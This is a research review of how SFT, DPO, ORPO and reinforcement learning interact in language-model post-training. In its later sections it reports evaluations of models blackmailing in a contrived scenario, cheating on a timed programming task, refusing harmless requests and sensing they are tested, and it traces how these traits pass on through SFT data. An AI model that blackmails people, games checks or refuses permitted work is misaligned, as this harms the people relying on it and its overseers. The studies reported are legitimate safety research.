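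Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of both stages in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*. They asked a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to critique its own solutions, and kept the critiques that reached the right answer. They trained the model on these critiques with SFT, then used reinforcement learning to reward reflection that a stronger model judged useful. They then gave each version the same set of answers to the AIME 2024 problems, written by a different model. Seven of those answers were correct.

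| Version | Fixed | Broken | Right after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 6 of 30 |
| After SFT | 4 | 1 | 10 of 30 |
| After reinforcement learning | 9 | 1 | 15 of 30 |

This fits the pattern in which SFT starts the ability and later training strengthens it. But part of the improvement may come from the model being more willing to discard a bad draft. The three versions averaged 55.6%, 60.2% and 63.1% when solving the same problems directly, so each would have scored higher by ignoring the draft. The test is also weak evidence of how well the models correct their own mistakes.

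Unlike most of the other studies, this one varied the supervised stage before reinforcement learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved more during reinforcement learning after SFT on critiques than after no SFT or SFT on its own correct solutions. Yet SFT on critiques had barely changed the model's average score on four benchmarks, from 47.2% to 47.3%. As in the DPO and GRPO results discussed earlier, the score after SFT did not reliably predict the results of the next stage.

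### Checkable and open-ended answers

When answers are either right or wrong, a good reviser leaves most correct drafts alone. Demonstrations that always end in a better answer teach the model to change correct drafts too, which is why STaR turned correct answers into wrong ones on a fifth of the problems. When to revise depends on the mistakes the model currently makes, which change as it trains. Later training on the model's own attempts can expose it to those mistakes, and the reward is exact when answers can be checked. SFT can still introduce the routine of checking and revising.

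An essay or a piece of advice can almost always be improved, so a model that always tries to improve its draft is usually right to do so, and it doesn't need to find an error first. Demonstrations can teach general ways to improve a draft, such as covering what the user asked for or adding a missing detail, and these apply to drafts from any source. The mismatch that undermines SFT in mathematics should therefore do less harm. This may be why EVOLVE's supervised refinement examples helped much more in chat than on MATH.

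Open-ended answers pose a different problem for the later stage, because the reward depends on what a judge considers better. PASR trained a model on about 40,000 general questions, with a model judging each answer against a reference. Han and colleagues classified 2,678 of the resulting refinements and found that most brought the answer back to the task or added information. In one, a model planning a script to collect medical papers added a step to extract findings from the abstracts. Their example of "error correction" only fixes formatting the model had forgotten.

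Nine of PASR's ten benchmarks have checkable answers, so they mostly test whether these habits carry over. The exception is summarisation, where a judge scores similarity to a reference summary. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's summarisation score from 36.3 to 53.0, while SFT left it at 36.3. But on Qwen2.5-14B, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 60.5 to 53.2, while SFT raised it slightly to 61.3.

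## Changing the order of the stages or merging them

SFT and preference training adjust the same parameters. When they run one after the other, the second stage minimises only its own loss, so it can undo part of what the first stage taught. DPO's reference model gives limited protection, because the loss compares the two models only on responses in the preference data, and the trained model's answers to the SFT prompts can still change.

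Instead of finishing SFT before starting preference training, developers can alternate between the two or merge them into one loss. Research on alternating suggests that a strict sequence produces a worse model than necessary. Research on merged losses suggests that a separate SFT stage improves the model.

### How much a later stage undoes

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) measured forgetting across two rounds of DPO, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Both used HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons from Anthropic. For the first goal, the table gives the reward margin, which measures how much more the model favours the chosen responses than the base model does.

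| Order | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.925 | 0.707 |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.731 | 0.228 |

The model lost 24% of the margin in one order and 69% in the other, but both times it stayed above the neutral baseline on its first goal. The two goals conflicted from the start, since training for harmlessness alone left accuracy on the helpfulness pairs at only 38.1%. SFT and DPO differ in their losses as well as their data, so these percentages may not apply to the usual pipeline.

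### A proof that training in sequence can fall short

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, studied the problem mathematically. They judge a model by a mixture of the two losses,

λ · L_DPO + (1 − λ) · L_SFT

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on preferences. The question is how close each way of training gets to the lowest possible value of this mixture.

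The analysis assumes that the model scores each response with a weighted sum of fixed features of bounded size, and that softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes only the weights, much like training only the last layer of a language model. Both losses are then convex, or bowl-shaped, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The losses are not convex when training changes a whole language model, so the results describe a simplified case.

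Fernando and colleagues proved that, for some datasets, DPO followed by SFT always ends a fixed distance above the lowest possible mixed loss, however long both stages run.

Their proof uses a model with a single parameter, θ, one preference pair and one SFT example. The losses are

L_DPO = log( 1 + exp(θ/2 + 5) )

L_SFT = log( 1 + exp(−θ/2) )

DPO lowers θ and SFT raises it. These are the losses at a few values of θ:

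| θ | DPO loss | SFT loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 0.08 | 7.50 | 3.79 |
| −5 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 0 | 5.01 | 0.69 | 2.85 |
| 5 | 7.50 | 0.08 | 3.79 |

With equal weights, the best value of θ is −5. A long DPO stage pushes θ below −10, and an equally long SFT stage then pushes it up to 0 or higher, where the average loss is at least 0.25 above its minimum.

However, θ passes through −5 on its way up. Stopping SFT there would give the best possible model, so the failure in this example comes from running the second stage too long. With many parameters, the path from one optimum to the other may miss the best compromise, and stopping early would then only reduce the damage.

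The proof also depends on data chosen to conflict, and it applies DPO before SFT, as when someone fine-tunes a model that has already had preference training. The usual pipeline runs SFT first. Fernando and colleagues looked for conflicts between their real SFT and preference datasets and found some similar prompts with very different answers, but they describe this evidence as inconclusive.

### Alternating between the two objectives

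One remedy is to minimise the mixed loss directly, but computing both losses at every step takes more time and memory. Fernando and colleagues propose two methods that use less of both by updating the model on one objective at a time.

At each step, ALRIGHT picks DPO with probability λ and SFT otherwise, then makes one ordinary update on a batch of the matching data. On average, this update points in the same direction as an update on the mixed loss. Under the assumptions above, the gap to the lowest possible mixed loss shrinks in proportion to log T / √T, where T is the number of steps.

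MAXRIGHT instead chooses the objective that is further behind:

1. Train the model on each objective separately to estimate the lowest loss each can reach.
2. During the main run, measure how far each loss is above that value. Multiply the DPO gap by λ and the SFT gap by 1 − λ.
3. Update the model on the objective with the larger result, then return to step 2.

If λ is 0.5 and the DPO and SFT losses are 0.3 and 0.5 above their lowest values, the next update is SFT. To save time, the practical version measures both gaps only every few steps (ten in most experiments). Between measurements, it uses stored values and updates only the one for the objective it is training. Measuring every 1,000 steps made the model swing back and forth between the objectives. MAXRIGHT has no convergence proof like ALRIGHT's.

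The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B with LoRA, using Alpaca-GPT4 (instructions with answers by GPT-4) for SFT and HH-RLHF for DPO. The sequential runs did SFT before DPO and divided four epochs between them. Each cell gives accuracy on MMLU, then how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answers to those in the HH-RLHF test set.

| Method | λ = 0.25, or 3 epochs of SFT and 1 of DPO | λ = 0.5, or 2 and 2 | λ = 0.75, or 1 and 3 |
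|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2% / 57.2% | 72.8% / 65.6% | 72.7% / 59.4% |
| Mixed loss | 73.5% / 81.9% | 73.4% / 84.2% | 72.3% / 88.4% |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7% / 88.3% | 72.7% / 85.8% | 75.5% / 87.3% |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4% / 86.6% | 73.4% / 86.1% | 74.2% / 83.8% |

The new methods raised the win rate by 20 to 31 points and changed MMLU scores by between −0.8 and +2.8 points. Directly minimising the mixed loss also gave high win rates but took up to 58% longer than sequential training, whereas ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added little or no time. MAXRIGHT does require extra preliminary runs, but a developer can reuse their results for other values of λ.

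The large gain in win rate is hard to attribute to less forgetting alone. The joint runs stopped once they reached a target based on an earlier ALRIGHT run, while the sequential runs had no stopping rule. The one-parameter example shows that running a second stage too long can by itself produce a poor result.

The win-rate prompts also came from the preference dataset, which the sequential model had trained on last. If forgetting caused its low score, the model must have lost something it learned from the SFT data, perhaps some of GPT-4's style, which a GPT-4 judge would probably favour.

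Experiments with the smaller Pythia-1B used the opposite order, with five epochs of DPO followed by one of SFT. That one epoch left the model biased towards the SFT objective, so the last stage can have an influence far out of proportion to its length.

### ORPO, a merged loss

Alternating keeps two datasets and two losses. Odds ratio preference optimization, the ORPO method from the code-security experiments, is designed to need only a single loss on preference pairs, with no earlier SFT stage and no reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, define it for each pair as

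L = −log P(y⁺ | x) − α · log σ( log odds(y⁺ | x) − log odds(y⁻ | x) )

P is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, which adjusts for length, and the odds are P / (1 − P). The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response, averaged over its tokens, so it takes the place of the SFT stage. The second term falls as the odds of the chosen response rise relative to those of the rejected one, and α sets its weight.

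Suppose P is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, and α is 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral-7B. The SFT term is then 0.69 and the weighted preference term is 0.05. The gradient pushes the chosen response up about 16 times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down, so with these settings ORPO is mostly SFT with a small penalty on rejected responses.

Hong and colleagues added the penalty to stop SFT from raising the probability of rejected responses along with that of the chosen ones. In their test on OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, ORPO made the chosen responses about as likely as SFT did and made the rejected ones less likely.

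In ORPO's first results, a model trained without a separate SFT stage scored about the same as one trained in two stages. Mistral-7B trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback scored 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2 (without length control), and the two-stage Zephyr scored 11.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. This suggested that a separate SFT stage was unnecessary, but the two models also used different training data.

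The direct comparisons had weak baselines. When Hong and colleagues ran SFT and then DPO on Llama-2-7B, they could not evaluate the outputs. With Microsoft's Phi-2, the same sequence scored 0.8%, compared with 6.4% for ORPO. Results this poor probably come from a problem in the training setup, so ORPO's higher score is little evidence about whether one stage is better than two.

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) found ORPO the slowest method per epoch in its comparison, even though ORPO should take less compute per batch than DPO. ORPO needs half as many forward passes because it doesn't run a reference model. The same experiments support the earlier finding that ORPO depends less than DPO on starting from an SFT model.

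### One stage against two

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested whether ORPO would do better with a separate SFT stage. They also tested ASFT, a similar method that doesn't compare the two responses directly. Its preference term is

−log P(y⁺ | x) − log( 1 − P(y⁻ | x) )

This expression separately rewards a high probability for the chosen response and a low one for the rejected response. The term for the chosen response is the SFT loss, so ASFT's full loss includes it twice. ORPO's preference term equals the same expression plus a correction that depends on both responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore suspected that the explicit SFT term would be redundant after an SFT stage.

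They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, using only its chosen responses for SFT, so the two-stage runs had no additional data. The one-stage runs could last two epochs to keep the budgets similar. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, full loss | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| SFT, then the full loss | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| SFT, then the preference term only | 24.1% | 16.4% |

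SFT alone scored 6.7%, and SFT followed by DPO scored 23.4%. Separating the stages raised ORPO's score by 9.3 points, to about DPO's level, and ASFT's by 1.9 points.

Putting SFT first helped only when the second stage dropped the explicit SFT term. When the second stage kept the full loss, both methods did worse than their one-stage versions. The SFT term keeps pulling the model towards the exact wording of the chosen responses, which the first stage has already taught. The low scores may therefore be due more to giving SFT too much weight than to merging the stages. In the one-stage runs, the best weight on the preference term was 1, the highest value tried, so a larger weight might have narrowed the difference.

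Gorbatovski and colleagues also added a β setting, which multiplies the log odds inside the preference term. For a single pair, changing ORPO's β affects the size of an update but not its direction. A higher β makes updates shrink sooner once the model ranks the pair correctly, so more of the training goes to pairs it still ranks incorrectly.

The abstract of the February 2025 version reports gains on AlpacaEval 2 of 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT, and attributes them to the SFT stage and β together. In the paper's results, however, these gains came from tuning β alone, in models that had already gone through SFT on UltraChat. The ICML 2026 version keeps the figures and the inconsistency. The SFT stage itself added the 9.3 and 1.9 points in the earlier experiment. That experiment used different SFT data, so adding the two sets of gains would be misleading.

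The abstract also describes the improved methods as matching DPO, but ASFT scored lower. With β tuned, it reached 20.8%, compared with 26.8% for DPO and 28.3% for ORPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute most of the differences between methods to whether the loss compares the two responses directly, as it does in ORPO and DPO. In the ICML version, the same pattern appears on Mistral-7B, but the differences are small on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

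A short SFT stage provided most of the benefit. All the methods reached at least 95% of their full score when SFT used about 10% of UltraChat, or some 21,000 examples. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the benefit of SFT for later DPO had largely levelled off after about 19,000 examples.

### Why a separate stage can help while a strict sequence hurts

The two groups of researchers defined success differently. Fernando and colleagues used separate datasets for SFT and DPO and wanted a model that did well on both. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same chosen responses in both stages and scored only the final chat ability, so forgetting the SFT examples lowered the score only if it made the answers worse.

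Using the same data also reduces the conflict between the SFT and DPO losses. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) also points out that minimising the SFT loss requires giving the chosen response all the probability, while minimising the DPO loss does not. A model that gives it 100% minimises both. The losses therefore share an optimum when they use the same pairs, although DPO can still move the model away from it. With two unrelated datasets, they may have no optimum in common.

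A separate SFT stage helps at the start of training, when the model rarely gives usable answers, while forgetting happens later. A developer could therefore run a short SFT stage and then either alternate between SFT and preference updates or add a weak SFT term to the preference loss. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT already rely on some separate SFT, because the reference model in their DPO loss was trained with SFT on 24,000 examples.

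The mathematics results in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) support putting SFT first. The paper examined mixed methods, which combine example solutions with reinforcement learning in a single stage. On Llama-3.1-8B, SFT alone averaged 33.9, which was 12.4 points above the best published result from a mixed method. LUFFY, one of the mixed methods, ran into the cold-start problem, and its reward rose little over 500 steps. Merging SFT with preference training may hurt performance less, because even bad answers can be ranked.

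Once SFT has taught the model the required format, the order of the remaining stages is more flexible. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that went through DPO after reinforcement learning. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tests DPO and GRPO in both orders, always after SFT.

A pipeline without a standalone SFT stage may teach the same skills earlier. *Thomson* (2026) reports that SFT quickly damaged general abilities in a model that had already been aligned, even when the data included general examples. Its developers replaced the SFT stage with DPO, adding an SFT component where a task needed one. They had put instruction-style examples into the preceding round of continued pretraining, so DPO still started from a model recently trained to follow instructions.

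## Evidence from released and production models

Most of the experiments described so far changed part of the training of one small model. Developers of released models run the whole post-training sequence at full scale, and some publish scores after every stage.

Meta's Llama 3 (2024) went through six rounds of SFT and DPO, and the latest model generated many of the SFT examples for the next round. Tülu 3 (2024) used one pass of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) adapted the Tülu 3 recipe for its OLMo 2 models (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025) and kept the same order for Olmo 3.

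### Olmo 3 after each stage

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores after each stage for both versions of the model: Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. The table covers the 32-billion-parameter models. LiveCodeBench tests programming, PopQA tests recall of facts, and IFBench, which the team did not use during development, tests instruction following.

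| Test | Think: SFT → DPO → RL | Instruct: SFT → DPO → RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.5 | 35.4 → 49.6 → 54.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 → 34.4 → 47.6 | 29.7 → 36.3 → 39.7 |
| MMLU | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 |
| PopQA | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |
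| Safety | 64.8 → 65.3 → 68.8 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |

DPO improved chat, mathematics and programming in both the Think and Instruct versions, but by very different amounts. On AIME 2025, it added 4.5 points to Think and 15.1 to Instruct. Think's SFT data already contained long worked reasoning, so there was less left for DPO to improve. Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern on that test, adding 1.8 points to Think and 34.6 to Instruct.

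Think and its 7-billion-parameter version both became slightly worse at following precise instructions during DPO. The paper reports the larger model's IFEval score after DPO as 80.6 in one place and 82.3 in another. Reinforcement learning then raised both models' scores above their pre-DPO levels, probably because part of the reward came from programs that checked whether a response met each constraint.

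PopQA scores rose during DPO and fell during reinforcement learning in both versions at both sizes. The changes probably reflect how readily the models produce facts they have already learned.

Reinforcement learning after DPO can erase all of DPO's gain on a chat benchmark. Ai2 continued Think's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1. IFBench rose from 47.6 to 68.1 and safety from 68.8 to 83.6, but AlpacaEval fell to 69.1, the same score as after SFT, even though the reinforcement learning included chat prompts graded by a model. The loss isn't inevitable, since the smaller Think model's AlpacaEval score rose slightly during reinforcement learning.

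Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO and chose among the resulting models partly by their scores on these same tests, so the reported gains are probably a little too high.

### More SFT or DPO

Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether DPO's benefit came only from the chosen responses. Following the delta learning hypothesis, they had Qwen3-32B write the chosen response to each prompt and the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B write the rejected one. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Think model that had already been through SFT, using either more SFT on the chosen responses or DPO on the pairs.

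| Model | Average on ten tests |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 70.3 |
| After more SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| After DPO | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses | 83.2 |

Ettinger and colleagues found that more SFT lowered their model's score on all ten tests, although the examples came from a model that scored 13 points higher. They suspect that these examples were worse than those their model had already learned from. In Geng and colleagues' experiments with Tülu, SFT on a stronger model's responses had helped.

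The choice of prompts may also have contributed. Mathematics made up about 38% of the SFT examples but only about 10% of the preference prompts, so the extra SFT moved the model towards a different mix of tasks. DPO used the same prompts without causing the same damage, which fits the earlier suggestion that it disturbs less of what a model has already learned.

Ai2's method of building preference pairs strongly affected which skills improved. For Instruct, Ai2 first updated an older method in which several models answer each prompt and a GPT model grades the answers. With newer models and a better judge, the average score was 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from OLMo 2's preference data. Ettinger and colleagues attribute this to nearly all the responses being good, which left little difference within each pair. When they included weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected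 response, the average rose to 57.4.

Pairs based only on model size did about as well, averaging 57.6, but lowered IFEval from 83.2 to 78.6. A larger model's response can be better in many ways unrelated to following the instruction. Combining the two kinds of pairs brought IFEval back to 83.0 and raised the average to 60.4. More than two thirds of the gain in the average came from one reasoning test, BIG-Bench Hard, so the combination helped less broadly than the average suggests.

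### Does DPO make reinforcement learning more effective?

Ai2 published a comparison of four 7-billion-parameter Think models that had all been through SFT. One had no further training, one had DPO, one had reinforcement learning, and one had both. Each model's score is its average over the same ten tests.

| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Without DPO** | 70.1 | 71.9 |
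| **With DPO** | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points and reinforcement learning alone added 1.8. If the gains were additive, the two together would reach 74.5; the actual score was 74.1. Ettinger and colleagues state that reinforcement learning brought greater improvements after DPO, but on this average it added 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 without it. The final model was better with DPO because reinforcement learning started from a better model. Each model had only one run, so the 0.4-point shortfall isn't evidence that the stages interfere.

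The model with DPO kept its lead on AlpacaEval throughout reinforcement learning, but the two models ended up level on OMEGA, a mathematics test that the reinforcement learning targeted directly.

DPO also increased the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. Preference training can therefore sometimes do more than reshape existing behaviour, which is what Zhao and colleagues say it usually does.

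The model that scored best after DPO was again not always the best one to train further. For Instruct, Ai2 limited how much longer the chosen response could be than the rejected one in its chat data. This lowered scores after DPO, especially in mathematics, but raised them after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that a model with shorter answers makes better use of a fixed limit on response length during training.

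The comparison can't show whether SFT was necessary, because all four models had it. Ai2 also trained RL-Zero versions, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and they improved considerably at mathematics. But Ai2 had deliberately put instruction examples and reasoning traces into the last part of the base model's training, so, as in *Thomson*, earlier training had covered some of what SFT usually teaches. Of two early base models the team compared, the one with too little reasoning data did not learn to write longer reasoning.

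### Online preference training in Ministral 3

Olmo 3's preference pairs came from other models and stayed fixed during training. Mistral's 3-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, described in *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), generated their own pairs during preference training. After SFT, the model writes two responses to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one. The DPO loss uses these probabilities instead of treating one response as the certain winner.

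According to *Ministral 3*, this online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either SFT or DPO on fixed pairs, though the paper gives no figures for that comparison. Some models fall into endless repetition, and Mistral's online training automatically treats a response that does so as the loser. A fixed dataset may contain no such responses, so DPO on fixed pairs may fail to discourage them, as with the gibberish in Song and colleagues' example.

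Mistral trained its reasoning models with SFT, then reinforcement learning, then online DPO. After reinforcement learning, the models were good at hard problems but weaker in conversation. Online DPO substantially improved the chat scores of the two larger models. The smallest showed no significant gain on public benchmarks, although Mistral's own human evaluators preferred the version trained with DPO. Olmo 3.1 lost its chat gains when reinforcement learning followed DPO, so putting preference training last may preserve them, but neither developer published a comparison of the two orders.

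### Gemini with SFT alone

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Engels et al., 2026) studies the largest models in this literature. Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran SFT with the Gemini data on pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the production versions, which had also gone through the later training stages.

The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

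- In short ethical dilemmas, a model judge recorded how often each model made the wrong decision and how often it seemed aware of being tested.
- Safety tests measured unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless requests that merely looked harmful.
- In a programming task, the model had to speed up an algorithm timed by a script it couldn't edit, and a judge looked for cheating.
- The models also answered 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, and judges looked for a range of unwanted behaviours.

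The two kinds of model had similar scores throughout. Engels and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, which they hadn't expected. They don't extend the claim to other model families, and they warn that future versions of Gemini may differ.

They also note that many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts are probably false alarms, which can hide real differences between models. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of good responses from both models, true rates of 0.5% and 1% would appear as about 5.5% and 6%.

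The experiment is good evidence that, after SFT, these scores didn't depend on the later stages. It doesn't show that SFT was necessary, because there are no scores for the models before SFT or for models that skipped it. One reader of the post pointed out that this leaves it unclear how much pretraining contributed to the scores. Another suggested that Google's later safety training might be ineffective, in which case a developer with better methods would see a larger difference.

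The result doesn't hold for Olmo 3 Think, whose safety score rose by half a point during DPO but by 18 points over the full course of reinforcement learning. The Gemini tests also leave out mathematics, most programming and the quality of ordinary answers, where Olmo 3's later training stages brought large gains.

### Preference training inherited through SFT data

Calling a model "SFT only" can be misleading, because the example responses often come from a teacher model that has already been through preference training or reinforcement learning. SFT can then pass on what the teacher learned in those stages, even if the student never trains on a preference pair. For instance, most of Olmo 3 Think's example responses came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, both trained with reinforcement learning.

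Mistral compared two internal versions of Mistral Medium 3 as teachers for the SFT of smaller models. One version had only been through SFT, and the other had also had preference training. *Ministral 3* reports that students of the preference-trained version were always substantially better. The advantage remained after the students had their own preference training, so that stage did not simply replace what they had learned from the teacher.

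Mistral's SFT trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the text of a response, so ordinary SFT may transfer less from teacher to student. Even so, removing a student's preference stage doesn't remove all the effects of preference training, because some can come from the teacher. This kind of ablation will therefore underestimate how much preference training contributed to the final model.

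OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a habit rewarded in one personality could spread to other responses by accident. ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. Responses in its optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The reward used to train that personality favoured responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. As the words became more common in responses with the Nerdy instructions, they also became more common in responses without those instructions.

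OpenAI then found many examples containing the same words in the SFT data for a later model, GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a reward encourages a habit, the model's responses become SFT data, and SFT makes the habit stronger. However, GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the reward may also have affected the model directly. OpenAI did not report a training run that separated this direct effect from the effect of the SFT data.

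### Swapping the teacher

Google DeepMind ran a more controlled test in its follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026). The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and kept them fixed while changing who wrote the responses. One set had Olmo's original responses, and the others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They trained the pretrained-only version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set and measured three traits of Gemini models:

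- **Date confusion:** how often the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises documents from that year.
- **Blackmail:** how often it resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario.
- **Negative emotion:** how strongly it expresses distress after being told repeatedly that it is wrong.

Date confusion and blackmail appeared after training on Gemini's responses but not on Olmo's original ones. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the student's scores also tended to follow the teacher's. Since the prompts and the starting model were the same each time, the responses must have caused the difference. However, students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers.

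Negative emotion followed a different pattern. It fell when the team switched from Gemini's own SFT prompts to Olmo's, and with Olmo's prompts it hardly varied with the teacher. After training on the same data, Olmo's base model also showed much less of it than Gemini's, so pretraining seems to matter too. The three traits therefore can't all come from a single "Gemini personality" that SFT either passes on or doesn't.

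The team then changed the responses to only some of the 10,000 prompts. For 734 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. Using Olmo's responses for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the date confusion, while using Gemini's for only those prompts and Olmo's for the rest produced it. Changing the responses to the 540 prompts that led to role-play had the same effect on blackmail, perhaps because Gemini treats the blackmail scenario as a role to play.

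Dropping these prompts had almost no effect. If the rest of the responses came from Gemini, the model still doubted the date or resorted to blackmail. Google DeepMind suggests that the model picks up the behaviour from related behaviour in the remaining data, either because that data contains milder versions of the trait or because the model infers what kind of assistant would write such responses. A replacement response gives the model a direct example of what to do instead.

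The team describes these subsets as both necessary and sufficient for the traits. Replacing the responses removed the traits but dropping the prompts did not, so the subsets were necessary only in that their responses could not be replaced without losing the traits. Ablations of whole stages have the same ambiguity, because removing a stage can give a different result from replacing it.

Blackmail was also easier to introduce than date confusion. Training on Gemini's responses to 89 prompts that at least one of the two models had refused was enough to increase it. Olmo hardly ever noticed that blackmail was possible, so its low score probably reflects limited ability rather than better behaviour. But ability can't explain the whole effect of the teacher model. Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's responses noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other versions, and even when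 it noticed, it blackmailed less often.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found much the same problem with Olmo's own SFT data. They removed the examples that seemed most responsible for habits such as bold formatting or telling users "your feelings are valid", but after retraining, most of the habits were barely weaker. A developer who filters a teacher's responses to remove unwanted effects of the teacher's preference training may therefore remove less than expected.

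### Public checkpoints and controlled training

Many ablations run a stage with settings tuned for a different starting model. Zephyr's DPO-only run, for example, used a learning rate chosen for a model that could already chat. Comparing the stages of a released pipeline avoids this problem because its developers have tuned each stage for the model it receives. But they also tune each stage with the later ones in mind, so the score after an early stage is not the best that stage could achieve alone. Ai2 accepted lower scores after DPO to make Instruct more concise.

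Public checkpoints also let outside researchers find when a behaviour changed. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values in the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. A longer account, *Where do LLM values come from*, describes a test of nearly 44,000 questions, each setting two of 265 values against each other. Ai2's safety score for the same model rose only from 89.5 to 89.9 during DPO, so the apparent effect of a stage depends on the measure.

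Even when a change is traced to one training stage, either the method or the data could have caused it. Sun and colleagues could predict many of the value changes from the preference data alone, before training, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Ai2 describes related work that traced Olmo's worse handling of harmful requests to individual preference pairs. That work also found that preference training made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Both results suggest that the particular pairs Ai2 used caused the changes, so DPO on other pairs might not weaken safety.

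Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied public checkpoints and then ran a controlled experiment. He asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The models' internal states distinguished the two kinds of text well, but their answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two models with a checkpoint for every stage, the change came during SFT.

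SFT itself could have been harming this kind of judgement. To find out how much the data mattered, Laubrock trained models on SFT datasets that were identical except for 2,000 added examples, each a news text with the correct answer. The added examples improved the answers for newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them for chat messages, so the model tended to call human messages AI-written and AI messages human.
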